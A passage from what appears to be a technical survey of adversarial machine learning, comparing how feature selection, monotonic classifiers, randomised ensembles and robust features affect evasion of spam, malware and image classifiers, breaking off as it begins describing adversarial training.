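Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ × g(xᵢ)) + c × ‖w‖

which is ordinary training with a penalty on the weights. The proof has a few mild conditions, one of which is that no linear classifier separates the training data perfectly.

Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, a paper that precedes their study of transfer, apply this result to evasion. Each attacker's norm has a matching penalty:

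| Attacker's norm | Matching penalty | Weights it tends to produce |
|---|---|---|
| L1 (sparse changes) | L∞, the largest weight | Many weights of equal size |
| L2 (dense changes) | L2, as in a standard support vector machine | Many weights of different sizes |
| L∞ (dense changes) | L1, the sum of the weights | A few large weights, the rest zero |

Selecting features with an L1 penalty therefore suits a defender who expects L∞ attacks, but not one who expects sparse attacks. The theorem does not guarantee protection against evasion, because it covers only a limited total change to the training data, while an evasion attacker can change every malicious input at test time.

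To measure how evenly a classifier spreads its weights, Demontis and colleagues define weight evenness as

E = ‖w‖₁ / (d × ‖w‖∞)

where d is the number of available features. E is 1 if all the weights have the same size and 1/d if only one weight isn't zero. It is therefore 1 for classifier A and 0.25 for classifier B. For the weights (4, 2, 1, 1), it is 8 / (4 × 4) = 0.5.

Even weights have a practical drawback, since a phone or an embedded device runs faster if most of the weights are zero. As a compromise, Demontis and colleagues propose the octagonal regulariser:

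(1 − ρ) × ‖w‖₁ + ρ × ‖w‖∞

The regulariser is named after the shape of the region it allows when there are two weights. A higher ρ favours even weights, and a lower ρ favours fewer features. The penalty is 8 − 6ρ for classifier A and always 4 for B, so A has the lower penalty if ρ is above 2/3 and B does if ρ is below.

One study tested support vector machines with five different penalties on spam and malicious PDFs. The spam filters started from the 200 words with the highest information gain, and the PDF detectors from 114 keyword counts. Each of five runs used 500 messages or files for training and 500 others for testing. The attacker had perfect knowledge and could add or remove words in spam but only add keywords to PDFs.

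The machine with the L∞ penalty resisted these sparse attacks best on both datasets, as the theory predicts. The octagonal version was reasonably secure and used far fewer features. In a demonstration on an image of a "9", the L∞ and octagonal versions resisted a sparse attack better, while the standard machine and one that combines L1 and L2 penalties were better against a dense L2 attack.

Classifiers with more even weights weren't always more secure. On PDFs, the octagonal machine resisted attacks better than the standard one, although its weights were less even. An attacker who can only add keywords can exploit only the weights that lower the score, but E is computed from all the weights. The researchers also tuned each machine to balance accuracy, evenness and sparsity, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty.

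### Distances with 784 and 10 features

Bao and colleagues measured the effect of feature selection on logistic regression by increasing an L1 penalty step by step, so that fewer features kept a nonzero weight. Their three datasets were 14,251 images of the digits 7 and 9 with 784 pixels each, 1,770 ransomware and benign programs described by 232 system-call counts, and 11,944 PDFs described by 114 keywords.

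For each model, they searched for the smallest perturbation, measured in L1, L2 and L∞, that changed the label. The attack follows the whole gradient and moves the result back into the perturbation budget, as PGD does, although they describe it as an adaptation of JSMA. The table compares the digit model that used 10 pixels with the one that used all 784. The normalised distance is the raw distance divided by f^(1/p), where f is the number of features the model uses and p is 1, 2 or ∞.

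| Attacker's norm | Raw distance with 10 pixels, relative to 784 | Reported normalised distance with 10 pixels, relative to 784 |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | About one third | 4 times |
| L2 | Somewhat smaller | 7 times |
| L∞ | 10 times | 10 times |

The raw distances fit the two-classifier example. The smaller model was easier to evade in L1 and harder in L∞. In L2, the distance stayed roughly the same until only 10 pixels remained.

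The fourfold gain in L1 does not follow from the raw distances. If the full model's raw distance is three times as large, dividing the distances by 784 and 10 should give the small model a gain of 784 / (3 × 10), or about 26 times. For a fourfold gain, the full model's raw distance would have to be about 20 times as large. The L2 figures are consistent. The square root of 784/10 is about 8.9, so a sevenfold gain implies that the small model's raw distance was about a fifth smaller.

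Using fewer features also made the models less accurate. Bao and colleagues averaged the three normalised distances into a security score and compared it with accuracy:

| Data | Features kept | Security score, relative to the full model | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 100 | About 2 times | About 1.5% |
| Digits | 10 | 5 times | About 4.5% |
| Ransomware | 50 | 2 times | Very small |
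| Ransomware | 10 | About 3.5 times | About 6% |
| PDFs | 10 | Reported as an increase of "0.7 times" | 0.3% |

The fivefold average gain on digits is also hard to reconcile with the separate gains of 4, 7 and 10 times for the three distances. The normalised L∞ distance can't be smaller than the other two, so these gains should raise the average at least sevenfold. These discrepancies don't change the direction of the results, but they leave the exact trade-off between accuracy and security uncertain.

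### Should the cost be divided by the number of features?

If every feature lies between 0 and 1, the largest possible distance is f^(1/p), so the normalised distance is the share of that maximum that the attacker uses. Normalising divides classifier A's L1 distance by 4, its L2 distance by 2 and its L∞ distance by 1, because A has four features. B's distances stay the same because it has one feature. The normalised distances are 0.25 for A and 0.5 for B in every norm, so B, which has fewer features, now looks twice as hard to evade, even for an L1 attacker.

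This is partly built into the formula. For a linear classifier,

L1 cost / f = L∞ cost × E

where E is the weight evenness of the features in use. The normalised L1 cost is therefore the L∞ cost adjusted for evenness. It largely repeats the L∞ result and does not measure the effort of a sparse attacker.

The division makes sense for comparing images of different resolutions. If a higher resolution splits every pixel into four, a change that looks the same to a viewer has four times the L1 size, and dividing by the number of pixels corrects for this. Bao and colleagues took the factor f^(1/p) from Carl-Johann Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, who used it to keep the signal-to-noise ratio constant across input sizes.

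Feature selection doesn't make the object any smaller. If a model reads only 10 pixels of a 784-pixel image, a viewer still sees all 784. A spammer's effort likewise depends on how many words she changes, whatever the size of the filter's vocabulary. Suppose she has to change 15 words to evade a filter that counts 1,000 words, and 30 to evade one that counts 20,000. Those changes are 1.5% and 0.15% of the words each filter counts, so the smaller filter looks ten times as secure by percentage, although evading it takes half the work.

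The result also depends on which features we count. If we count the three features that B ignores, f becomes 4 and B's normalised L1 cost drops from 0.5 to 0.125, even though B's predictions and the attack stay the same.

A proportional measure could still be useful if a detector uses only the selected features, because a larger relative change might be easier to detect. Bao and colleagues tested this with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures how much two sets of inputs differ. It compares the average similarity of inputs within each set with the average similarity between the sets.

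On digits, the MMD between altered and ordinary images was 10 to 100 times as large as that between two sets of ordinary images. As the number of features fell, both values grew at roughly the same exponential rate, so the difference between them widened but their ratio hardly changed. Bao and colleagues conclude from the wider difference that attacks become easier to detect. However, a detector has to distinguish attacks from ordinary variation, which also grew.

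The way they measured similarity may explain much of the growth. They used

K(x, z) = x·z / (‖x‖₁ × ‖z‖₁)

If all f features of both inputs have the same value, this equals 1/f. Cutting the number of features from 784 to 10 then makes it about 78 times as large, even without an attack. MMD also compares whole sets of inputs, so it doesn't measure what share of altered inputs a detector would catch at a given false positive rate.

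The raw distance is therefore the better measure for attackers such as spammers and malware authors, for whom each change takes effort. Under L∞, the two measures are equal because the divisor is 1.

### Sparse attacks on other classifiers

*Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (Grosse, Papernot and colleagues, 2016) tested feature selection on neural networks that detect Android malware. The Drebin collection it used describes 129,013 apps by 545,333 yes-or-no features. The attacker had perfect knowledge and could add up to 20 features to an app's manifest, the file that lists its components and permissions. The attack, a version of JSMA, repeatedly added the missing feature whose gradient indicated the largest increase in the network's "benign" score.

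The attack succeeded on about 62% of the malware that the ordinary network had classified correctly. Most of the networks with fewer features were easier to evade. When Grosse and colleagues kept up to about 1,600 features with the highest mutual information, which ranks features much as information gain does, the attack succeeded at least 70% of the time. It also needed fewer additions, about 12.5 per app instead of 15. They suggest that each remaining feature has a greater effect on the result, which is consistent with the L1 row of the two-classifier example.

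Removing features did not always raise the attack's success rate. The rate was about 60% with 1,700 features, and it fell by about 8% for one network that dropped only very rare features. The baseline is also uncertain, because Grosse and colleagues compare the mutual-information networks with a rate of 62% but elsewhere report 69.35% for a network of the same design trained on the same proportion of malware. If the baseline is 69.35%, a rate of 70% is hardly an increase.

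Bao and colleagues describe experiments from 2014 in which Fei Wang and colleagues found that classifiers with an L1 penalty lost accuracy more slowly under attack than those with an L2 penalty. This seems to contradict the theory, but the simulated attacker picked the features to change at random, which favours classifiers with few features. Lowering a random feature by 1 always reduces classifier A's score by 2. It reduces B's score by 4 a quarter of the time and otherwise has no effect, so the average reduction is 1. An attacker who knows the weights can reduce B's score by 4 every time.

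### Dense attacks on other classifiers

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*, removed weights from classifiers of handwritten digits. In a linear classifier that separates two digits, removing a weight is the same as dropping a pixel. In each of up to 16 rounds, they removed a third of the remaining weights and retrained the classifier.

Accuracy under an L∞ attack tended to rise as more weights were removed, until ordinary accuracy began to fall. The average L2 distance needed for evasion stayed about the same or fell slightly. For the digits 1 and 7, it fell from 2.010 to 2.001 after the first round of removal. Both results match the theory.

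In deep networks, by contrast, moderate pruning increased robustness to both L2 and L∞ attacks, but heavy pruning could reduce it. For example, a LeNet-5 network with 99% of its weights removed was more vulnerable to both kinds of attack than the original, and the average L2 distance fell from 2.72 to 1.74. These results are weak evidence about feature selection, because a network can lose most of its internal connections and still use every pixel.

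Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers*, reduced the input differently. They described each image as a sum of N simple patterns called wavelets, kept the K largest coefficients and set the rest to zero. They then passed the rebuilt image to a linear support vector machine. Without this step, an L∞ attacker with budget ε can shift the score by ε × ‖w‖₁. They proved that, under certain assumptions, the step cuts the shift to about K/N of that amount if the attacker ignores the defense. If the attacker takes it into account, the remaining shift is larger by a factor that grows slowly with N.

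The table shows the accuracy on images of 3s and 7s when 2% of the coefficients were kept. The attacker could change each pixel by 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Attack | Without the wavelet step | With the wavelet step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.20% | 98.59% |
| Designed without regard to the wavelet step | 0% | 97.31% |
| Designed with knowledge of it | 0% | 94.62% |

This agrees with the prediction for L∞, but the defence keeps different coefficients for different images, unlike ordinary feature selection. The analysis assumes that the attack doesn't change which coefficients are largest. An attack designed to change this might do better than the one in the last row.

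In *Feature Vulnerability and Robustness Assessment against Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks*, McCarthy, Andriotis and colleagues used FGSM against a classifier that separates ordinary network traffic from denial-of-service attacks. FGSM cut the classifier's accuracy from 100% to 58.57%. They then repeatedly removed the feature that FGSM had changed most and retrained the classifier. Accuracy under FGSM rose to 78.63%, with no loss on unaltered traffic.

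The direction of the effect again fits the theory for L∞, but the size of the gain is uncertain. McCarthy and colleagues chose the number of features that gave the best accuracy, and the results varied between runs, with standard deviations of 15 and 8 percentage points. FGSM normally changes every feature by the same amount, so it is also unclear why some changes were larger than others. In a separate test, classifiers with fewer than five features were wrong about 40% of the time before any attack. Their accuracy could rise under attack because FGSM turned some wrong answers into right ones.

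### A test with the same change to every feature

In *On the Impact of Feature Reduction Techniques on Adversarial Attacks*, Meymani and Razavi-Far (2026) tested five types of classifier on a malware dataset with 16 classes and more than 260 features. Three of their four feature-reduction methods select features. The fourth, principal component analysis, combines features into a smaller number of new ones. Most of their tests involve poisoning or backdoors. They leave evasion to future work, but one of their attacks changes inputs at test time.

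That attack adds the same number to every feature of every test input. The researchers tried 1,000 numbers within a budget of 0.25 or 0.5 standard deviations and kept the one that most increased the classifiers' average loss. This is a weak form of L∞ attack because all the features have to move in the same direction. In the toy filter, whose weights are 3, 2, −1 and −2, subtracting 0.5 from every feature lowers the score by only 1. An attacker who could choose a direction for each feature would lower it by 4. (This treats the word counts as numbers that can take any value.)

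Judged by accuracy, all four methods helped the support vector machine and the neural network against this attack. They did not consistently help random forests, and principal component analysis made nearest-neighbour classifiers considerably more vulnerable. Ranking features by permutation importance or mutual information helped most often.

Meymani and Razavi-Far measured the benefit of feature reduction with a "mitigation score", the drop in performance under attack before feature reduction minus the drop afterwards. If an attack lowers a classifier's accuracy from 95% to 60%, and a reduced version's from 50% to 40%, the drops are 35 and 10 points. The score is +25, even though the reduced version is less accurate both with and without the attack. A classifier that gave every input the same label would have no drop. A positive score therefore doesn't show that feature reduction made a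 classifier more accurate under attack.

The table sorts the results by the attacker's budget. The prediction comes from linear classifiers and assumes that dropping features concentrates the weights on the remaining ones.

| Study | Attacker's budget | Evasion with fewer features | Does it fit the prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biggio, Fumera and Roli | Number of words | Easier than for the best large filter | Yes |
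| Li and Vorobeychik | Weighted number of changes | Usually easier | Yes |
| Grosse and colleagues | 20 added features | Mostly easier | Mostly |
| Bao and colleagues, raw distance | L1 | Easier | Yes |
| Bao and colleagues, raw distance | L2 | About the same, easier with 10 pixels | Broadly |
| Bao and colleagues | L∞ | Harder | Yes |
| Guo and colleagues, linear models | L2 | About the same or slightly easier | Yes |
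| Guo and colleagues, linear models | L∞ | Harder | Yes |
| Marzi and colleagues | L∞ | Harder | Yes |
| McCarthy and colleagues | L∞ | Harder | Yes |
| Meymani and Razavi-Far | Same change to every feature | Mixed | No clear prediction |

### Which features the defender drops

The number of features can matter less than whether the attacker can change them. In experiments by Grosse and colleagues, the attack succeeded most often, up to 99% of the time, against a network trained only on features from the manifest. That network had 233,727 features, far more than the networks whose features were chosen by mutual information. But the attacker could only add features to the manifest, so dropping every feature computed from the app's code removed the ones the attacker could not change.

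A defender can also reduce the number of features without creating gaps for the attacker to use. Li and Vorobeychik group equivalent words and use one feature per group, which records whether any word in the group occurs. If "free" and "complimentary" are in the same group, replacing one with the other does not change the classifier's input. In their experiments, this grouping made classifiers significantly harder to evade by substitution.

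## Selecting features with an attacker in mind

Ordinary feature selection keeps the features that best separate the classes, without considering how an attacker might change them. A defender can instead choose features that make evasion harder, such as the conserved features of malicious PDFs, which a file needs in order to work. Other methods measure the difficulty of evasion directly, rule out whole directions of attack, or vary the features from one prediction to the next.

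### Wrapper-based adversarial feature selection

A wrapper method trains the classifier on many candidate feature sets and keeps the set that works best. Wrapper-based adversarial feature selection (WAFS), which Zhang and colleagues proposed, adds the hardness of evasion to the criterion. It looks for the m features that maximise

G + λ × S

where G is the classifier's accuracy on unaltered inputs, S is its hardness of evasion, and λ sets how much S counts. The forward version works as follows:

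1. Start with no features.
2. Add each unused feature to the set in turn, train a classifier on the result, and estimate its accuracy on data held back from training.
3. Attack that classifier and average the smallest changes that get malicious samples past it.
4. Divide each candidate's hardness by the highest value among the candidates, so that λ has the same meaning for small and large feature sets.
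5. Keep the feature with the highest total.
6. Repeat until the set has m features.

The backward version starts with all the features and removes one at a time.

Suppose that adding "invoice" to a spam filter's features gives an accuracy of 95% and a hardness of 4 words, while adding "click" gives 94% and 6 words. An ordinary wrapper method would add "invoice". With λ = 0.5, the totals are 0.95 + 0.5 × 4/6 = 1.28 for "invoice" and 0.94 + 0.5 × 6/6 = 1.44 for "click", so WAFS adds "click".

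The simulated attack follows the gradient until the input crosses the decision boundary, then moves it as close to the original as it can without crossing back. It runs once from the malicious sample and once from the nearest legitimate one, in case the first search gets stuck in a flat region. It keeps whichever result is closer to the original.

Zhang and colleagues tested WAFS on spam and malicious PDFs:

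| | Spam | PDFs |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 25,220 legitimate and 50,199 spam emails | 5,591 benign and 5,993 malicious files |
| Available features | 500 words | 114 keyword counts |
| Classifier | Linear support vector machine | RBF support vector machine |
| Version of WAFS | Forward, λ = 0.5 | Backward, λ = 0.9 |
| Training samples per run | 2,500 | 500 |
| Number of runs | 5 | 10 |
| Feature sets compared | 100, 200, 300 and 400 words | 23, 46, 68 and 91 keywords |
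| Largest budget | 20 changed words | 50 added keywords |

The experiments compared WAFS with an ordinary wrapper method that selected the same number of features. Each was judged by its detection rate, the share of malicious samples caught when the threshold was set to flag 1% of legitimate ones. The attacker had either perfect or limited knowledge of the classifier. In the limited-knowledge spam test, the attacker knew the selected words and trained a surrogate classifier on 500 emails.

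Without an attack, the two methods performed about equally well. On spam, WAFS had a significantly higher detection rate under attack in every comparison, at both levels of attacker knowledge. The PDF results varied more between runs, possibly because the training sets were smaller. Only a few differences were significant against an attacker with perfect knowledge. Against one with limited knowledge, WAFS was significantly better with 23, 46 and 68 keywords once the attacker could add more than three keywords.

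WAFS made evasion harder but didn't prevent it. An attacker with only a surrogate classifier could still get almost any spam message past the filter by changing up to 20 words. The significance tests compare feature sets of equal size, so they show that the defender's choice of features matters, but not that selecting 100 words is safer than keeping all 500.

### The cost of simulating attacks

The forward version evaluates 45,050 candidate sets to select 100 of 500 words. With the five-fold cross-validation that Zhang and colleagues used, this requires training about 225,000 classifiers, not counting any trained to tune their settings. An ordinary wrapper method trains just as many, but WAFS also runs attacks on them. Zhang and colleagues consider the extra time acceptable because a defender usually selects features before putting the classifier into use.

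Weight evenness would be a substitute that takes less computation, since it requires no simulated attack. To test it, Zhang and colleagues trained 200 linear classifiers on 200 samples each and found almost zero correlation between weight evenness and hardness of evasion. They suggest this is because weight evenness does not take the data into account.

The classifiers with weights (2, 2, 2, 2) and (4, 0, 0, 0) show how this can happen. When their scores are equal, the first takes a larger L1 change to evade. But if typical malicious inputs score 1 on the first and 4 on the second, evasion takes L1 changes of 0.5 and 1, so the classifier with less even weights is harder to evade. The result doesn't rule out a general relationship between weight evenness and difficulty of evasion. If the 200 classifiers differed only in their training samples, their weight evenness may have varied too little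 to reveal one.

Selecting features during training also saves time. *Adversarial LassoNet* (2026) uses the gradient to estimate the worst small perturbation of each training input, then uses that perturbation to drop unstable features. This avoids a separate attack on every candidate set, but the method is designed to make feature selection stable, not to protect against evasion.

### One-sided selection

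In the PDF experiment, the attacker could only add keywords, and WAFS mainly selected keywords that were more common in malicious files. This makes sense because adding such keywords doesn't make a file look more legitimate. If attackers can only increase feature values, Zhang and colleagues suggest applying this idea directly by preferring features with low values in the legitimate class, a method that requires no simulated attack.

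Suppose the designer of the toy spam filter drops "meeting" and "report", which lower the score, and keeps the other weights. The score is now 3 × prize + 2 × free − 1, and a spammer can't lower it by adding words. But the filter also loses evidence that a message is legitimate. A colleague's message with one "free", one "meeting" and one "report" used to score −2 and get through. It now scores 1, and the filter blocks it.

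Dropping features isn't always enough. The score of an RBF support vector machine can fall when a count rises far above those in the training data, even if the keyword is typical of malware. To rule this out, the designer needs a monotonic classifier, one whose score never falls when a feature value rises:

if xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ for every feature i, then g(x) ≤ g(x′)

Then an attacker who can only increase feature values can't get any sample the classifier already catches past it, even if she knows the whole model. As Microsoft points out, she would have to remove malicious features instead of adding clean ones.

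### Monotonic malware detectors

Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, built such a detector for Windows programs. They went through 13 categories of features from an earlier detector and judged which changes an attacker could make cheaply without breaking the malware. They kept eight categories, with about 100,000 of the 200,000 features, and redesigned some of them:

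| Feature | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Imported functions | Merged the two ways of importing each function | Imports are easy to add and harder to remove, but switching between the two ways is easy |
| Packers, tools that hide a program's contents | Replaced one feature per packer with one for any packer | Switching packers is easy, but giving them up makes malware easier to detect |
| Digital signatures | Set to 1 if a given trusted company has not signed the program | Signatures are easy to remove but hard to obtain |
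| Number of file operations | Converted to yes-or-no features, such as "at least 32 files opened" | Extra operations are easy to add |
| Network addresses and header data | Dropped | Attackers can change them in either direction |

The data came from 1.1 million programs scanned between 2011 and 2014. For each of five dates, Incer and colleagues trained on 500,000 earlier scans and tested on the next 40,000. The monotonic detector caught an average of 61.9% of malware with 1.0% false positives, while an ordinary detector using all the features caught 74.6% with 0.9%. Incer and colleagues call this gap of about 13 percentage points the "cost of security". The two detectors differ in both features and learning constraints, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from each.

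The guarantee depends on the judgements in the table. For example, Incer and colleagues assume that attackers won't remove an imported function, although they accept that malware authors could probably do the same thing another way.

A defender can recover most of the lost accuracy by flagging a program if either an ordinary or a monotonic detector flags it. One such combination caught 73% of malware with about 1% false positives. The monotonic detector caught 56%, and attackers couldn't hide that malware with the changes considered easy to make, but they could still hide the other 17%. Used alone at a similar false positive rate, the monotonic detector caught about 62%, so combining the detectors reduces the share of malware that is certain to be caught despite those changes.

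### Why fewer features can make monotonic detection worse

In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) measured what several Android malware detectors lose when they are made more secure. They used 224,965 apps from Google Play, training the detectors on those from 2021 and testing them on those from July 2022 to December 2024. Each month, the detectors also learned from 400 newly labelled apps.

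The table gives F1, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct (100 is perfect). The last column gives the attack success rate against the ordinary version, which is the average monthly share of malware that this version caught before the attack but missed afterwards. The attacker had perfect knowledge and could add up to 100 code fragments from benign apps. The monotonic versions still caught all the malware they had caught before the attack.

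| Detector | F1, ordinary | F1, monotonic | Attack success, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 30.5 | 23.6 | 100% |
| Boosted trees | 38.1 | 23.9 | 100% |
| Standard neural network | 37.5 | 13.1 | 100% |
| Max-pooling network, 10,000 features | 42.9 | 35.0 | 97.1% |
| Max-pooling network, all features | 48.1 | 38.4 | 96.5% |

The standard network adds up the contributions of an app's features, so benign features can offset malicious ones. If a malicious feature contributes 5 to an internal value and a benign one contributes −3, the total is 2. A max-pooling network keeps only the largest contribution, here 5, and adding features can't lower it. The max-pooling network is therefore monotonic if its final layer has non-negative weights, whereas the standard network needs them in every layer. When Herzog and colleagues constrained only the standard network's final layer, F1 fell to 17.5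 and the attack still succeeded every time.

Selecting fewer features also made one kind of secure classifier, the monotonic detector, less accurate. If a benign app has all the selected features of a malicious one, the detector must score the benign app at least as high, so it can't flag the malicious app without flagging both. Herzog and colleagues report that this problem affects 32% of malware when the detector uses 10,000 selected features, but only 3% when it uses every feature.

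Whether the monotonic network's protection justifies its lower F1 without attacks depends on how often attackers alter their apps. Without attacks, the ordinary max-pooling network with all features had an F1 9.7 points higher than the monotonic one. When the attacker altered every malicious app and the detectors retrained on some of the altered apps, the ordinary network's F1 fell to 36.7, slightly below the monotonic network's 38.4. The ordinary network's F1 fell to 30.3 when the attacker also tried to keep altered apps from being chosen for labelling.

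Attackers can still evade a monotonic classifier by removing malicious features. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) found that monotonic detectors did best against insertions, but that detectors trained to resist both insertions and deletions did better against unrestricted attacks. *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (2021) gives the name of a hash function as an example of a feature that attackers can change freely. A detector of scripts that secretly mine cryptocurrency may look for that name, but the script's author can use an alias.

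*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) proves that any robust detector can be rewritten as a monotonic one by transforming its features. The transformation can use the robust detector's own verdict as the only feature, with 1 for "malicious". An attacker can't change this feature from 1 to 0, and a classifier that repeats it is monotonic. Finding a useful transformation is difficult without already having a robust detector.

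### Randomising the features

A defender can also make it harder to predict which features will matter. In the random subspace method, many classifiers each use a random subset of the features and vote on the label. As *EnsembleSHAP* (2026) notes, changing a few features can affect only the votes of subsets that contain at least one of them. If there are 1,000 features and each classifier uses 50, changing ten features leaves about 60% of the classifiers unaffected. If each uses 500, only about 0.1% are unaffected. Small subsets limit the attacker more but give each classifier less information. For some voting schemes, this argument gives a certificate of robustness.

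Random feature nullification, which Qinglong Wang and colleagues proposed in 2017 for malware detection, sets some of each input's features to zero at random, both during training and in use. Suppose the toy spam filter ignores each of its four words with a probability of one half every time it scores a message. A spammer adds "report" five times to the message that contains "prize" once and "free" three times. The ordinary filter delivers the altered message, but the randomised one blocks it if it ignores "report" and counts at least one of the two spam words, which happens 37.5% of the time. However, the randomised filter blocks the original message only 75% of the time, while the ordinary filter always blocks it. Training with the same randomisation could reduce this gap.

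A spammer who knows the scheme can adapt by also adding "meeting" nine times. Either word is then enough to get the message delivered, and the filter blocks it only 19% of the time, but she has to add 14 words instead of five. Alternatively, she can send the five-word version twice, for an 86% chance that at least one copy arrives.

Other methods combine randomisation with deliberate feature selection. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensemble Classifiers by Diversified Feature Selection* (Zhang, Li and Ren, 2024) proposes one called AREC. (This Zhang is not the lead author of WAFS.) As Meymani and Razavi-Far describe it, AREC adds features one at a time, balancing accuracy against robustness, and trains a support vector machine after each addition. A random group of these machines then makes each prediction. Every machine uses the first feature selected, so changing that feature can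 affect all of them.

### RESSAP

*Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues, 2026) presents a related method, RESSAP, which uses an existing classifier to give each feature two scores. The first is permutation importance, and the second, robustness, is higher when adding a little random noise to the feature changes accuracy less. Their sum is called resilience.

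RESSAP builds half of its feature sets from the most resilient features, a quarter from the most important and a quarter from the most robust. It trains one classifier on each set, with noise added to the data, and uses a random third of the classifiers for each prediction.

The test used ten classifiers and 600 synthetic records with ten features each. The attacker saw only labels and used multi-line search, which looks for the decision boundary along many directions. The last column of the table gives the share of cases in which evasion took more queries than against an ordinary support vector machine.

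| Model | Accuracy without attack | Attack success | More queries than the ordinary machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary support vector machine | 94.2% | 100% | – |
| RESSAP | 96.5% | 32.5% | 78.1% |
| Without feature selection | 91.7% | 51.5% | 61.4% |
| Without random choice of classifiers | 96.5% | 35.6% | 65.5% |
| Without added noise | 97.2% | 36.8% | 68.3% |

Feature selection made the largest difference. Random choice reduced the attack's success rate by only about three percentage points, although it also made evasion take more queries. Much of the gain may come from simply using an ensemble, because RESSAP did much better than the ordinary machine even with one component missing.

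It may also come from the attack, because multi-line search was designed for classifiers in which one class occupies a convex region, with no dents or holes, and an ensemble need not have this shape. Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues did not test other attacks or an attacker who knew the scheme. With three of ten classifiers voting, there are only 120 possible combinations, and an attacker who knows them can look for an input that evades most of them. An attacker who can only query the model can send the same input several times and use the most common answer, which multiplies the number of queries but removes much of the uncertainty.

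### Robust and non-robust features in images

An image network usually learns its own features, each a pattern computed from many pixels, rather than using features its designer selected. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued that many adversarial examples exist because some of these patterns predict the label well but change easily.

With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if the average of y × f(x) is positive. It is robust if the average stays positive when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every input. Suppose one pattern averages 2 for cats and −2 for dogs, another averages 0.1 and −0.1, and the attacker can shift either by 0.3. Under attack, the average of y × f(x) falls to 1.7 for the first pattern, which is still useful, and to −0.2 for the second, which is not. Such non-robust features often look like noise to people. *Useful nonrobust features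 are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports that they are common in medical images too.

Ilyas and colleagues built new training sets to separate the two kinds. For the robust set, they altered each image until an adversarially trained network represented it internally like a different target image, and gave it the target's label. They then trained an ordinary network on the altered images. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. The table gives accuracy without an attack and robust accuracy under PGD with two L∞ budgets.

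| Training | No attack | Budget 3/255 | Budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary, robust images | 84.5% | 42.2% | 2.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% |

Training on robust images therefore gave some protection against small perturbations but almost none against larger ones.

Another experiment tested whether non-robust features are useful on their own. Ilyas and colleagues altered images so that a network mistook them for a random wrong class, then trained a new network on the altered images with those wrong labels. In the replication by Crawford and colleagues, the new network classified 62.0% of ordinary test images correctly, against 10% by chance. The alterations must therefore have contained real information about the classes.

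### Objections and later work

Preetum Nakkiran replied in 2019 that some adversarial examples are "just bugs". Nakkiran built adversarial examples that fooled one network but not others trained the same way. A new network trained on these examples learned almost nothing about the original task. Crawford and colleagues confirmed this result, and their network reached only 11.3% accuracy in the version with random labels.

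In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Ang Li and colleagues found that non-robust features lose much of their usefulness under other training methods, such as learning from unlabelled images. They regard these features as shortcuts specific to one way of training. They also found that networks trained on robust images did badly against stronger attacks, and suggested that robust features alone may not make a network reliably robust.

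Crawford and colleagues offer a different explanation for that failure. They trained four more copies of each network from different random starting points and measured how much each adversarial example changed the copies' outputs. A large change suggests that the attack used features the networks share, while almost no change suggests a bug in one network. By their broadest threshold, 64.3% of successful attacks on an ordinary network counted as bugs at a budget of 1/255, but only 0.2% did at 8/255.

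For the network trained on robust images, only 9.6% of successful attacks at 8/255 were bugs. The rest apparently used non-robust features, which the network had relearned from the supposedly robust images. Crawford and colleagues conclude that a training set alone doesn't determine which features a network uses, because that also depends on how the network processes the images. However, the copies in their test have the same design and training, so they could all share a flaw, which the test would count as a shared feature.

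*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes superposition as another explanation for adversarial examples. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap.

A defender can also select features inside the network. Meymani and Razavi-Far's latent masking method measures how much each neuron in the next-to-last layer changes under attack and treats those that change least as robust. The method substantially improved a network's resistance to PGD on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. But a neuron that is stable under one attack may change under another, and an attacker who knows which neurons the defender kept can target them.

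## Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the defender attacks a classifier as it learns and trains it on the altered inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this with FGSM in 2014. The modern form comes from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), which replaced FGSM with the stronger PGD and stated precisely what the training should achieve.

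### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that give the lowest average loss on the training data. Mądry and colleagues look instead for the weights that give the lowest average loss after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to every input:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here S is the set of allowed perturbations, such as those whose L∞ norm is at most ε, and E is the average over inputs x with true labels y. The inner maximization is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimization is the defender's.

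For a linear classifier with the hinge loss, the inner problem has an exact solution. The worst perturbation moves the score towards the wrong side by ε times the size of the weights in the dual norm, so the loss becomes

max(0, 1 − y × g(x) + ε × ‖w‖q)

Suppose a classifier with weights (4, 2, 1, 1) gives a malicious input a score of 2, for an ordinary loss of zero. An L∞ attacker with a budget of 0.2 can lower the score by 0.2 × 8 = 1.6, which raises the loss to 0.6. Training on the attacked input therefore favors a smaller sum of weights.

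A deep network has no such formula, so Mądry and colleagues approximate the maximum with an attack. For CIFAR-10, with pixel values from 0 to 255, the training loop runs as follows:

1. Take a batch of training images.
2. Move each image to a random point within an L∞ budget of 8, then run PGD for 7 steps of size 2.
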